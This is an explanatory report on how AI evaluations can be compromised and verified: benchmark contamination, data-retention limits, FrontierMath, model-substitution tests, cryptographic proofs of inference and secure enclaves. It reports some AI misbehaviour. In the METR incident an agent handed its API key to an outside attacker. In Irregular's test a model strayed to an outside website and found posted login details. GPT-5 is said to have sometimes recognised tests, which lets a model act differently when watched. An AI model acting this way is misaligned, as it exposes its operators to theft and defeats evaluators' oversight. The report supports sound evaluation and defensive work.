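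New questions don't help if the developer has prepared for the method of testing. Volkswagen, for example, cheated on a US emissions test that followed a published procedure. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 notice of violation, the inputs that the cars' software monitored precisely matched that procedure's parameters. The agency could have tested a different car every day and got the same misleading result. Bucknall and colleagues think it reasonable to suppose that Volkswagen could not have built such precise software if it had known less about the test.

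They also give an example that doesn't involve detecting the test. Suppose an evaluator scores a filter for harmful requests only by its true positive rate, the share of harmful requests it catches. A developer who knows this scoring rule, but hasn't seen any test questions, can make the filter block everything. The filter then catches 100% of harmful requests but is useless, because it also blocks every harmless one.

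This kind of preparation is hard to tell from real progress. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, roughly four times the previous record. According to The Decoder, its improvement over Claude Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of similar games. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, but that Witness results cannot show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that the results do not rule out broader gains in reasoning.

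Training on puzzle games in general is not cheating and may make a model better at many things, but it changes what a high score means. Evaluators who want to measure how a model handles an unfamiliar task have to keep the type of task private as well as the individual questions, and they can do so only until they publish the first results.

### What zero data retention covers

The main protection developers offer for test questions is zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts or answers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that the company's staff cannot review this material. Anthropic sets out the terms of its version in *API and data retention*.

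Customers have to apply for this treatment, and both companies make exceptions.

| Exception | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Some models | Can exclude a model for a particular customer, after written notice | Keeps prompts to its most capable models for 30 days by default |
| Suspected misuse | Can keep and read flagged content where it has excluded a model to investigate or prevent severe risks | Can keep flagged prompts and responses for up to two years |
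| Legal duties | Keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review | Can keep data where the law requires it |
| Some features | Does not cover batch processing, uploaded files or its evaluation tool | Does not cover batch processing, uploaded files or code execution |

The last row covers batch processing, which lets a customer submit many prompts as one job, so it suits a benchmark with thousands of questions. Anthropic's system stores each batch for 29 days. The software does not stop a customer with zero data retention from using the feature, so an evaluator could lose that protection by accident.

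A court can also override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, a US federal court hearing copyright claims by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied to ordinary API customers as well as ChatGPT users. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because the company had none of their data to preserve. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September. An evaluator relying on the usual 30-day deletion could have had its material held for months, so a promise never to store data is much stronger than a promise to delete it later.

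In 2026 the exception for powerful models became the most important one for evaluators. From 9 June, Anthropic required 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers who had zero data retention on other models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. By default no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when automated systems flag something, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

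These are sensible precautions against a curious employee, but they did not satisfy ARC Prize. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because its private questions would have been subject to the retention rule. Claude Opus 5 was not on Anthropic's list of covered models, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model's scores on the foundation's unpublished questions. A rule that Anthropic introduced for safety reasons therefore prevented, at least for a time, an independent measurement of one of its most capable models.

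Business customers objected too. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business. In August OpenAI announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing. The record of a customer's prompts stays on computers the customer controls, or is stored on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. Automated systems search the record for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of any alert.

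Two weeks later Anthropic partly gave way. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company announced a similar system that stores monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage, and offered eligible customers zero data retention until the system was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models released in November 2026, still lists 30-day retention as the default. The temporary exemption is for customers' "own internal business applications". An outside safety test does not obviously fit that description, so an evaluator should ask for explicit permission.

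### Why an outsider cannot verify deletion

An evaluator can't tell from what it receives through an API whether the server keeps a copy of its questions, because the server can return the same answers either way. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on a cryptographic method to guarantee that an API's operator is not logging what passes through it.

An auditor inside the company could learn more by reading the logging software and inspecting the storage systems. This would be much better than a promise, but the auditor would need to know every place a copy might have gone, including backups and error reports. The auditor would also see the systems only as they were on the day of the visit.

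An evaluator can also check for leaks by putting a distinctive false detail in a private question and later testing whether new models reproduce it. If one does, the question has leaked. The evaluator learns little if none does, since staff might have studied the question without training a model on it, or the model might not have memorised the detail.

Customer-controlled storage is an improvement because it gives the evaluator custody of the stored record, but it doesn't keep the test fully private. The developer's machines still have to process each question to answer it, and the evaluator still relies on the developer's statement that the monitoring software passes on only an alert. The developer may also retain information about the requests. Willing advises customers to ask whether a provider's "zero retention" includes metadata, telemetry and safety signals. These could reveal when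 the evaluator ran a test, how many questions it asked and what kind of danger they concerned.

Zero data retention is still worth having because it leaves less for a careless employee, a hacker or a court order to expose, and it gives the evaluator a contract to enforce if a leak comes to light. In 2025 it was unclear whether outside evaluations got this protection at all, but some now do. ARC Prize requires it from every provider it tests, and METR (2026) mentions having access to public models with zero data retention. It protects mainly against accidents, since a company willing to break its promise could do so with little risk of discovery.

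### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a developer's access to a test involved FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI had paid for. Epoch AI, a research organisation, created it from advanced mathematics problems meant to be far beyond existing models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%. According to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%.

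Epoch revealed only on the day of that announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions, apart from a separate holdout set. Epoch is free to test any model on the benchmark and publish the results, but OpenAI's access makes those results harder to interpret.

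Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and The Decoder reports that most of them believed only Epoch would use their work. After one of Epoch's contractors complained publicly, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. Besiroglu said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open about the partnership.

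OpenAI and Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. There is no evidence that this was untrue. Heavy use of the problems in o3 is also less likely because the benchmark was only a few months old. But a verbal agreement is about the weakest basis for trusting a vendor, and in December 2024 most readers of the o3 result did not know they were relying on one.

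The holdout set was supposed to solve this, because a model that had memorised the other problems would do noticeably worse on questions the developer had never seen. In January 2025, however, Epoch was still developing the set, and the project's lead said Epoch could not vouch for OpenAI's score until it had run its own test. The plan was for 50 problems, with OpenAI able to see the questions but not the solutions. This protection is limited, since a company with enough money can hire mathematicians to solve 50 problems.

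A set of 50 problems is also small. If a model's true success rate is 25%, the 95% margin of error on its score is about 12 points either way. A holdout set of this size could show that a score of 25% was almost entirely due to leaked answers, but not that the true figure was 20%.

OpenAI's access, and the delay in disclosing both that access and its funding, did more damage here than the funding itself. ARC Prize also accepts donations from AI companies, but it lists its donors publicly and gives them no access to its unpublished questions.

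### ARC Prize's three sets of questions

ARC Prize assumes that questions will leak, and divides its test questions into sets according to how widely each set has been shared. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the foundation's annual competition, describes this division for ARC-AGI-2, a test in which a model has to infer the rule behind a few example puzzles and apply it to a new one.

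| Set | Number of tasks in ARC-AGI-2 | Who can see the tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | Anyone | Learning the format and practising |
| Semi-private | 120 | ARC Prize, and the servers of the companies whose models it tests | Scores for commercial models |
| Private | 120 | A few trusted people | Final scores in the competition |

ARC Prize can keep its private test questions secret because competitors submit their systems as code, which runs where the organisers keep the questions. Developers of leading commercial models won't hand over their weights, so testers have to send the questions to the model. For this reason, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 only on semi-private questions.

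Under its current policy, ARC Prize requires zero data retention from all the providers it tests, but it openly accepts that some leakage may happen anyway. It therefore releases a new version of the benchmark, with new questions, roughly every year. Even a small risk of a leak adds up if an evaluator uses the same questions for years. If each model tested brings an independent 2% chance of a leak, a figure invented for illustration, the probability of at least one leak after *n* models is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10% after five models and 33% after twenty.

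ARC Prize also compares scores on the public and semi-private sets. Developers can train on public tasks, so a model may do better on those than on tasks it hasn't seen. If that gap shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. When outside teams submit systems for verification, the foundation accepts a new score only if the two scores are within 10 percentage points of each other for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The limits differ because the public and semi-private sets are closer in difficulty in some versions than in others.

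This comparison can help detect memorised answers to public questions, but the gap between the scores also shrinks when models can solve nearly everything, as Opus 5 did with 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. A developer that trains heavily on its own puzzles in the same style will raise both scores together, so the comparison reveals little about whether a model was prepared for that type of question.

### When the developer's help improves a test

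There is a good argument for letting developers see more. A model's performance depends heavily on how the tester sets it up, and the developer usually knows best how to do that. An evaluator who works alone may get poor results from a capable model and wrongly conclude that it is safe. In 2023, after METR tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach.

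After Opus 5 set its record on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol could reach 38.3% with two API settings turned on, several times the score ARC Prize had measured. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair if they were available to all API users and the company had not developed them for the test. ARC Prize now runs ARC-AGI-3 once with a minimal setup that is the same for everyone and once with the provider's own tools for managing long conversations, and publishes the results separately.

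But OpenAI's advice was about general settings, which a developer can explain without seeing any private questions. Bucknall and colleagues respond similarly to the argument for collaboration, saying that evaluators could get much of the benefit if developers gave them more access and more information about the model. They concede that evaluators would sometimes waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but think the extra independence may be worth it.

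An evaluator can usually give the developer a set of practice tasks, ask for help getting the best performance on them, and then run the private test without further assistance. This works less well when the method is secret, because realistic practice tasks would reveal it. The developer wants a high score on a reasoning benchmark, so it has good reason to suggest the best settings, but a high score on a test for dangerous abilities could delay a launch. For those tests, the evaluator should not assume that the developer has shared all its useful advice.

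Others might object that secret tests are hard for the public to scrutinise, so an evaluator could hide sloppy work just as a developer can. Bucknall and colleagues find this objection compelling and propose that an accreditation body inspect evaluators' methods, with more secrecy for tests involving national security. An evaluator can also publish questions once it has replaced them, so outsiders can judge the old test without spoiling the new one.

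### Leaks from evaluators

Developers have reasons to worry about evaluators' security. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list model theft, manipulation and data extraction among the risks of remote evaluation, and warn that some attackers may work for states. An evaluator with access to several companies' unreleased models is an attractive target and usually has a much smaller security budget than any of those companies.

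METR's precautions cover careless talk as well as theft. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can use the model or see its answers, and they work on a separate, secret copy of METR's software. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR also warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as the name of a meeting on a room-booking display, or a bet on a public forecasting site about something they know from work. Denying that METR has access to a certain model can also leak information, because people can then draw conclusions when METR declines to comment on another.

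These rules did not prevent two security incidents in 2026. In March, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server through a web application written largely by AI. A fault in the application silently disabled the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key, the password that lets a program use a developer's models. The agent supplied it, and the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

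METR was slow to notice because heavy use and strange error messages seemed normal for its evaluations, which often use huge amounts of computing. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill that might have alerted it. The damage was mainly financial because the key gave access only to public models and the researcher had no access to sensitive material. This is some evidence that METR's internal barriers worked.

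The second incident came closer to leaking confidential data. In early May, attackers began to probe METR's public systems, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to advanced models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query its database through the website where it publishes transcripts, and a bug let users reach unpublished evaluation data. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but some output from restricted models had ended up in it by mistake. METR took the faulty page down during its first response to the attack and put it back a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the page in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or seen any private data.

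METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a head of security and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. It already had a SOC 2 certification for its security controls when it published its account of the incidents, which confirms that a certificate is weak evidence about individual mistakes.

Mistakes by evaluators can also affect several developers at once. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the security evaluation company Irregular, describes a test in which a model strayed to an outside website and found login details posted there. The incident involved several of Irregular's customers, although the company found no evidence that any customer's data had leaked.

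An evaluator's own poor security can also compromise its test. Unpublished transcripts like those in METR's database can contain the tasks the model was working on. If they become public, any developer can train on them, even if the tested company has deleted its copy. An evaluator who asks a developer for zero data retention should therefore be ready to explain where it keeps the questions, who can read them, and how it would notice a theft.

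## Checking that the tested model is the model in use

An evaluator can keep every question private and still learn little if the wrong model answers them. The name on an answer doesn't settle the matter, because one name can cover several versions. For test results to apply to the model the public uses, both services need the same weights, settings and safeguards, and the developer has to handle the evaluator's requests like anyone else's. This can go wrong in three ways:

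- A different model answers. It might be smaller, have had extra training, or be a quantized copy, whose weights the developer has rounded so that it runs more cheaply.
- The same model runs with different settings or safeguards, such as other hidden instructions, a stricter content filter or less time to reason.
- The evaluator's account gets special treatment. The developer's software recognises the account, or the style of the questions, and handles those requests differently.

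Most research on this problem concerns customers who pay for an expensive model and get a cheap one. A safety evaluator has more reason to worry that the model it tested was more cautious than the one the public uses. Largely the same methods apply, because they test for any difference between two services.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

In April 2025, a version of Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Meta had submitted this version, called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", but released different weights to the public. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users quickly noticed the difference because the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had won votes.

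LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was customised and optimised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version of Maverick to the site and changed its rules. The public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a user's post that lists it in 32nd place.

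Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, calls this reply somewhat evasive, but notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. Meta left out the fact that the score did not apply to the model people could download.

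The label was accurate, but many people still drew the wrong conclusion from it. An evaluator needs to know both the tested version's name and how it relates to the released version. LMArena could correct the ranking without Meta's help because the weights were public. The two versions also wrote so differently that users noticed without measuring anything. A quantized copy, or one with a little extra safety training, would be much harder to spot.

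### Comparing samples of answers

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so different answers to the same prompt don't prove that they came from different models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the comparison of two models as a standard statistical test on many answers.

The tester collects one set of answers from a reference, such as its own copy of the published weights, and another from the service it wants to check, using the same prompts and settings. It then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or piece of a word). "The cat sat down" and "The cat lay down", for example, match in three positions. The distance between the two sets is:

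D = (average matches within the reference set) + (average matches within the served set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

If the same model wrote both sets, the three averages should be about equal, so D should be close to zero. Suppose the averages are 20, 20 and 17, so that D is 6. To find out how often chance would produce a difference that large, the tester mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new sets and calculates D again. If only eight of 1,000 such splits give a D of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.008. Gao and colleagues counted a p-value below 0.05 as a detection, so a service running the right model would still fail about one test in twenty.

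In simulations, they used 25 prompts from Wikipedia and an average of ten short answers per prompt. They altered five open-weight models by quantizing them, which rounds their weights, or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The test detected these changes with a median probability of 77.4%, but was much weaker against the mildest form of rounding. It also detected extra training more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples. This worked when the training data was computer code and the test prompts were ordinary text, which is encouraging for an evaluator who doesn't know what a developer might have changed.

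Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. If all 31 had matched the published weights, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged only one or two. Some services' outputs were further from those of the published weights than a different model's would have been.

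About six months after that paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined how a dishonest provider could evade this test and several others. It focused on quantized copies, which cost less to run and behave almost like the original.

| Method | What Cai and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to tell the original's answers from the copy's | Accuracy of 49% to 52%, no better than guessing |
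| Ask the model what it is | It names its family and developer, but gives its size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time; a hidden instruction can make it name another company |
| Compare scores on a benchmark | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and its quantized copy scored 77.8% |
| Turn off randomness and look for identical answers | Commercial services never exactly matched a local copy on 100 prompts, probably because of differences in hardware and software |
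| Use the equality test from Gao and colleagues | Detection falls to about the false-alarm rate when only 20% of the answers come from the quantized copy |
| Compare log-probabilities | The strongest of the software methods, but the tester needs a reference copy and the provider has to supply the numbers |

On smaller models, the equality test detected a quantized copy less than 20% of the time, even when the copy generated every answer. This is far below the median that Gao and colleagues reported across several kinds of change, so an evaluator should measure the test's power on a similar model before relying on a pass. Cai and colleagues also point out that a reputable provider running the right model can fail the test because its software does the arithmetic slightly differently.

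They also describe a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. Comparing answers to those questions can't expose the substitution, however many answers the evaluator collects, so the evaluator has to use prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

Newer tests are better at detecting partial substitution. The method in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) could detect a provider that replaced 10% of answers, using a few hundred requests that cost only cents. It also stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest services they tried. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a test that needs only the returned text. The test prompts the model to generate random content and uses the results to estimate what fraction of requests a service sends to another model.

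Closed models are harder to test because the evaluator has no copy to use as a reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, by comparing their answers with those of the official service. One service's answers under the names GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from OpenAI's. This method works well for catching a dishonest reseller, but it cannot catch a developer that serves the wrong model itself, because the reference answers would come from that same developer.

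An evaluator can still compare the service it tested with the one the public uses. It can save the answers to a few dozen harmless prompts during the evaluation, then send the same prompts after launch from an ordinary account that the developer can't link to the evaluator. If the answers differ significantly, the public is getting something other than what the evaluator tested. The cause could be different weights, a new filter or a routine software update, so the evaluator would have to ask the developer what changed.

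A match is weaker evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing an equality test does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. Two versions might continue Wikipedia articles the same way but respond differently to a request for help with a weapon. Outsiders also cannot run the comparison on a model that the company uses only internally, because they cannot open an ordinary account.

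### Proving which weights produced an answer

Cryptography can let an outsider check which weights a closed model is using without seeing them. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights. With each answer, the developer then supplies a proof that those weights produced the answer from the given prompt. If it is a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns nothing about the weights except that the computation was correct.

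A checker can verify such a large computation without repeating it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Redoing the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and compare A × (B × *r*) with C × *r*, which takes about three million. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, as long as the developer had to fix C before it knew *r*. Practical proof systems use more elaborate random checks that also keep the weights hidden. They can derive the random numbers from a hash of what the developer has already committed to, so the developer and the checker don't need to exchange messages.

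South, Camuto and colleagues applied this idea to evaluation in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. In their scheme, a developer publishes its test results together with proofs that the committed weights produced them. A user who later doubts an answer can challenge the developer to show that it came from the same weights. The paper demonstrates the scheme on various kinds of model, but the only language-model technology it covers is small transformers.

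Zero-knowledge methods were too slow to be practical for large models. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best of them as thousands of times slower than running the model normally (inference).

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a much faster system. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on the public weights of Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its network for each token. According to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), much of the speed comes from limiting the work to the roughly 17 billion weights, out of 400 billion, that are active for a token, and from proving requests in batches after the model has answered them. The speed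 for single requests below is from Razzaq, and most of the other figures are from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | About 39 minutes, which covers roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving speed on one H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second in batches, 17 for a single request |
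| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time | About 72 to 94 times what standard software needs to process the same text |

At the single-request speed, 1,000 tokens take about a minute. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for the same number of tokens from the same model.

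A developer could reduce the computation needed by proving only a sample of its answers. Suppose an outside party picked one request in 1,000 at random after the answers had gone out. Proving those answers would add about 7% to 9% to the GPU time for processing the text. If the developer had sent 5% of all requests to another model, 60 random checks would have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one of them. The developer must not know in advance which requests will be picked, and a missing proof must count as a failure.

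### Why honest answers can fail

That last condition is a problem for FlashProve, because an honest developer may be unable to produce a proof. FlashProve works on a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always chooses the highest-scoring token. Commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently, and usually choose tokens partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version, and none matched that version's first choice of token at every position.

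FlashProve also has a mode that tolerates some mismatches, but a reply that passes could have been produced in another way. A developer could instead serve the whole-number version to everyone, but that would mean changing the product to fit the proof.

Other limits keep FlashProve from everyday use. A request can have at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than a long conversation or an agent's transcript. The system works only with mixture-of-experts models, and it hides their weights but not their architecture, which many developers also keep secret. Infobae reports that the time it takes to generate a proof could leak information about the weights. The researchers used the proof-checking language Lean to prove the protocol's security properties, but the proofs do not cover the fast checking program written in C++. According to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*,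 neither Anthropic nor any other lab has current plans to use FlashProve.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to solve the arithmetic problem by proving what the ordinary software did. The system records the model's intermediate results during a normal run, then checks randomly chosen pieces of the computation, allowing each a small rounding error. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that *k* random checks all miss it is (1 − σ)ᵏ.

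By default, Song sets σ to one half and uses 105 checks in each of three groups. The chance of missing the fraud in one attempt is then 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Song assumes that a cheating provider might make up to 2⁶⁴ attempts and keep the most favourable one, but its chance of escaping detection would still be less than one in a trillion.

The weakness is the limit of one half, which lets a provider replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song argues that realistic cost-cutting would change more than this, since sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly the whole computation wrong. That is a reasonable assumption about a provider that wants to save money, but a safety evaluator has less reason to rely on it, because changing a few words can turn a refusal into an answer. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 691 checks per group and about 6.6 times as much proving work.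 The system is also at an early stage. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took about seven and a half minutes of GPU time.

Proofs that reveal some information about the weights suit open models better. *Sable* (2026) describes one such system and estimates that it would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

An auditor with access to the weights can use methods that need less computation. It can rerun a sample of logged requests and compare the results. It can also use a tool like the one described in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), which takes compact fingerprints of a model's intermediate calculations and can detect an unauthorised change to the model. Song notes that such checks require the weights, the full prompt and the random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices). An ordinary customer has none of these for a closed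 model with hidden instructions, but a developer could give them to an auditor working on its premises. Until proofs work on commercial services, such an audit is probably the more practical way to check a closed model.

### From the commitment to the public's model

Even a perfect proof shows only that an answer came from the model behind a particular commitment. Suppose a developer makes separate commitments to a cautious model, A, and a less cautious one, B. It uses A to answer the evaluator and B to answer the public, with a valid proof for each answer. Nobody will notice the substitution unless they compare the two commitments.

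Ticong therefore advises customers to get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity. An evaluator could be that party by printing the tested model's commitment in its report. Any customer could then check later answers against it. If the developer updated the model, the commitment would change, and readers would know that the evaluation covered an older version. But this works only if the developer supplies proofs to ordinary customers, because proofs that go only to the evaluator don't show which model produced anyone else's answers.

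Settings and safeguards need separate checks. FlashProve's commitment covers the weights but not content filters, so a developer could use the same weights with a different filter for the public. OpenAI supplied the UK AI Security Institute with a misconfigured version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, for example, and a proof about the weights might well have passed anyway. FlashProve-Next extends the commitment to hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens, but its first version does not cover separate content-filtering models.

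Agents add another gap because their behaviour depends on what their tools return. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing zero-knowledge systems for language models prove only the model's own computation. A provider could run the right model and feed it invented search results. Proofs also don't hide test questions from the provider. *NanoZK* (2026), which describes another proof system, states that the provider still sees each prompt in plain text.

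Remote attestation, in which a processor signs a statement of what software it is running, could cover more of the system with less overhead, though the evaluator would then have to trust the hardware. Neither method can show that the weights are safe, since a dangerous model's commitment is as valid as a harmless one's. A model that recognises a test, as GPT-5 sometimes did, can also behave differently in the test than in ordinary use with the same weights, and the proofs would be valid both times.

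## Running evaluations inside secure hardware

Proofs about a model's weights leave the evaluator's questions exposed. A trusted execution environment, also called a secure enclave, could protect both the weights and the questions. It is an area of a processor that hides its contents from everyone, including the machine's operator. The developer sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its questions. Software that both have approved then runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

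Running evaluations inside secure hardware would solve much of the mutual privacy problem, and in 2026 Google let outside evaluators try it on one of its commercial models. But an enclave protects much better against a remote attacker than against someone with physical access to the machine, who may be the developer under review.

### How an enclave works

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the process that the Google tests were built on:

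1. The chip isolates the enclave's memory. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
2. The enclave measures its software. Each layer, starting with the firmware, computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The chip signs a report of the measurements, using a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. This signed report is the remote attestation. It also contains a public key that the enclave has just created, so that others can send it messages nobody else can read.
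4. Each party checks the report. The manufacturer's certificates show whether a genuine chip signed it. The party then compares the measurements with those of the software it agreed to, and looks for a random number that it has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions.

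A matching hash shows that the enclave is running the expected file, but not what the file does. To learn that, someone has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to the same file. They can confirm this only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source gets an identical file. One honest person who compiles the source and gets a different hash can then expose a substitution.

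The approved software must also have no way to leak data. If it allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed the measurements. Enclave software therefore disables such features and restricts outgoing messages.

Reading all the code creates another privacy problem, because the code that runs a model can reveal the model's architecture, and the scoring code can reveal the evaluator's method. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out the sensitive lines. A tool then checks that the hidden lines use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of the functions on the list can send data out of the enclave.

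At the end, the evaluator has the answers or scores but not the weights. The developer knows the test ran but sees the results only if both sides agreed to that in advance. Whoever started the enclave can switch it off but has no other special privileges.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea from the evaluation to the public's use of the model. In the first of its three stages, which is optional, an enclave makes a smaller, quantized copy of the developer's model and signs a statement that the copy came from the original. In the second, an enclave runs the evaluator's test on the model and publishes a signed statement in a public log. This statement links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.

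In the third stage, members of the public use the model inside an enclave, which refuses to start if the model's hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result. This would prevent a developer from giving the evaluator a cautious model and the public a different one, provided the enclaves work and the developer runs its public service in them.

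The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and a quantized copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a summarisation test and ToxicChat, which checks for toxic answers.

| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 processor cores | GPU, unquantized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
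| Summary quality (BERT score, higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%. It doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger machine. Most of the slowdown came from running without a GPU, which Nitro Enclaves did not support. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes four and a half minutes. Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but their prices show that this is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave, and that the ratio with the enclave is about 48. They expected enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

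The scores also show a weakness in the first stage. A signed statement can prove that the smaller copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. The copy scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU, partly because it was quantized and partly because the GPU version could read longer inputs. An evaluator who tested only the copy might underestimate the original's dangerous abilities.

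Users of the prototype have to trust Amazon, which designs the enclaves and operates the machines. The paper relies on memory encryption to keep out attackers with physical access. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, disputes this, saying that Nitro has no memory encryption and offers no protection against an Amazon insider who can reach the hardware.

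### The enclave pilots

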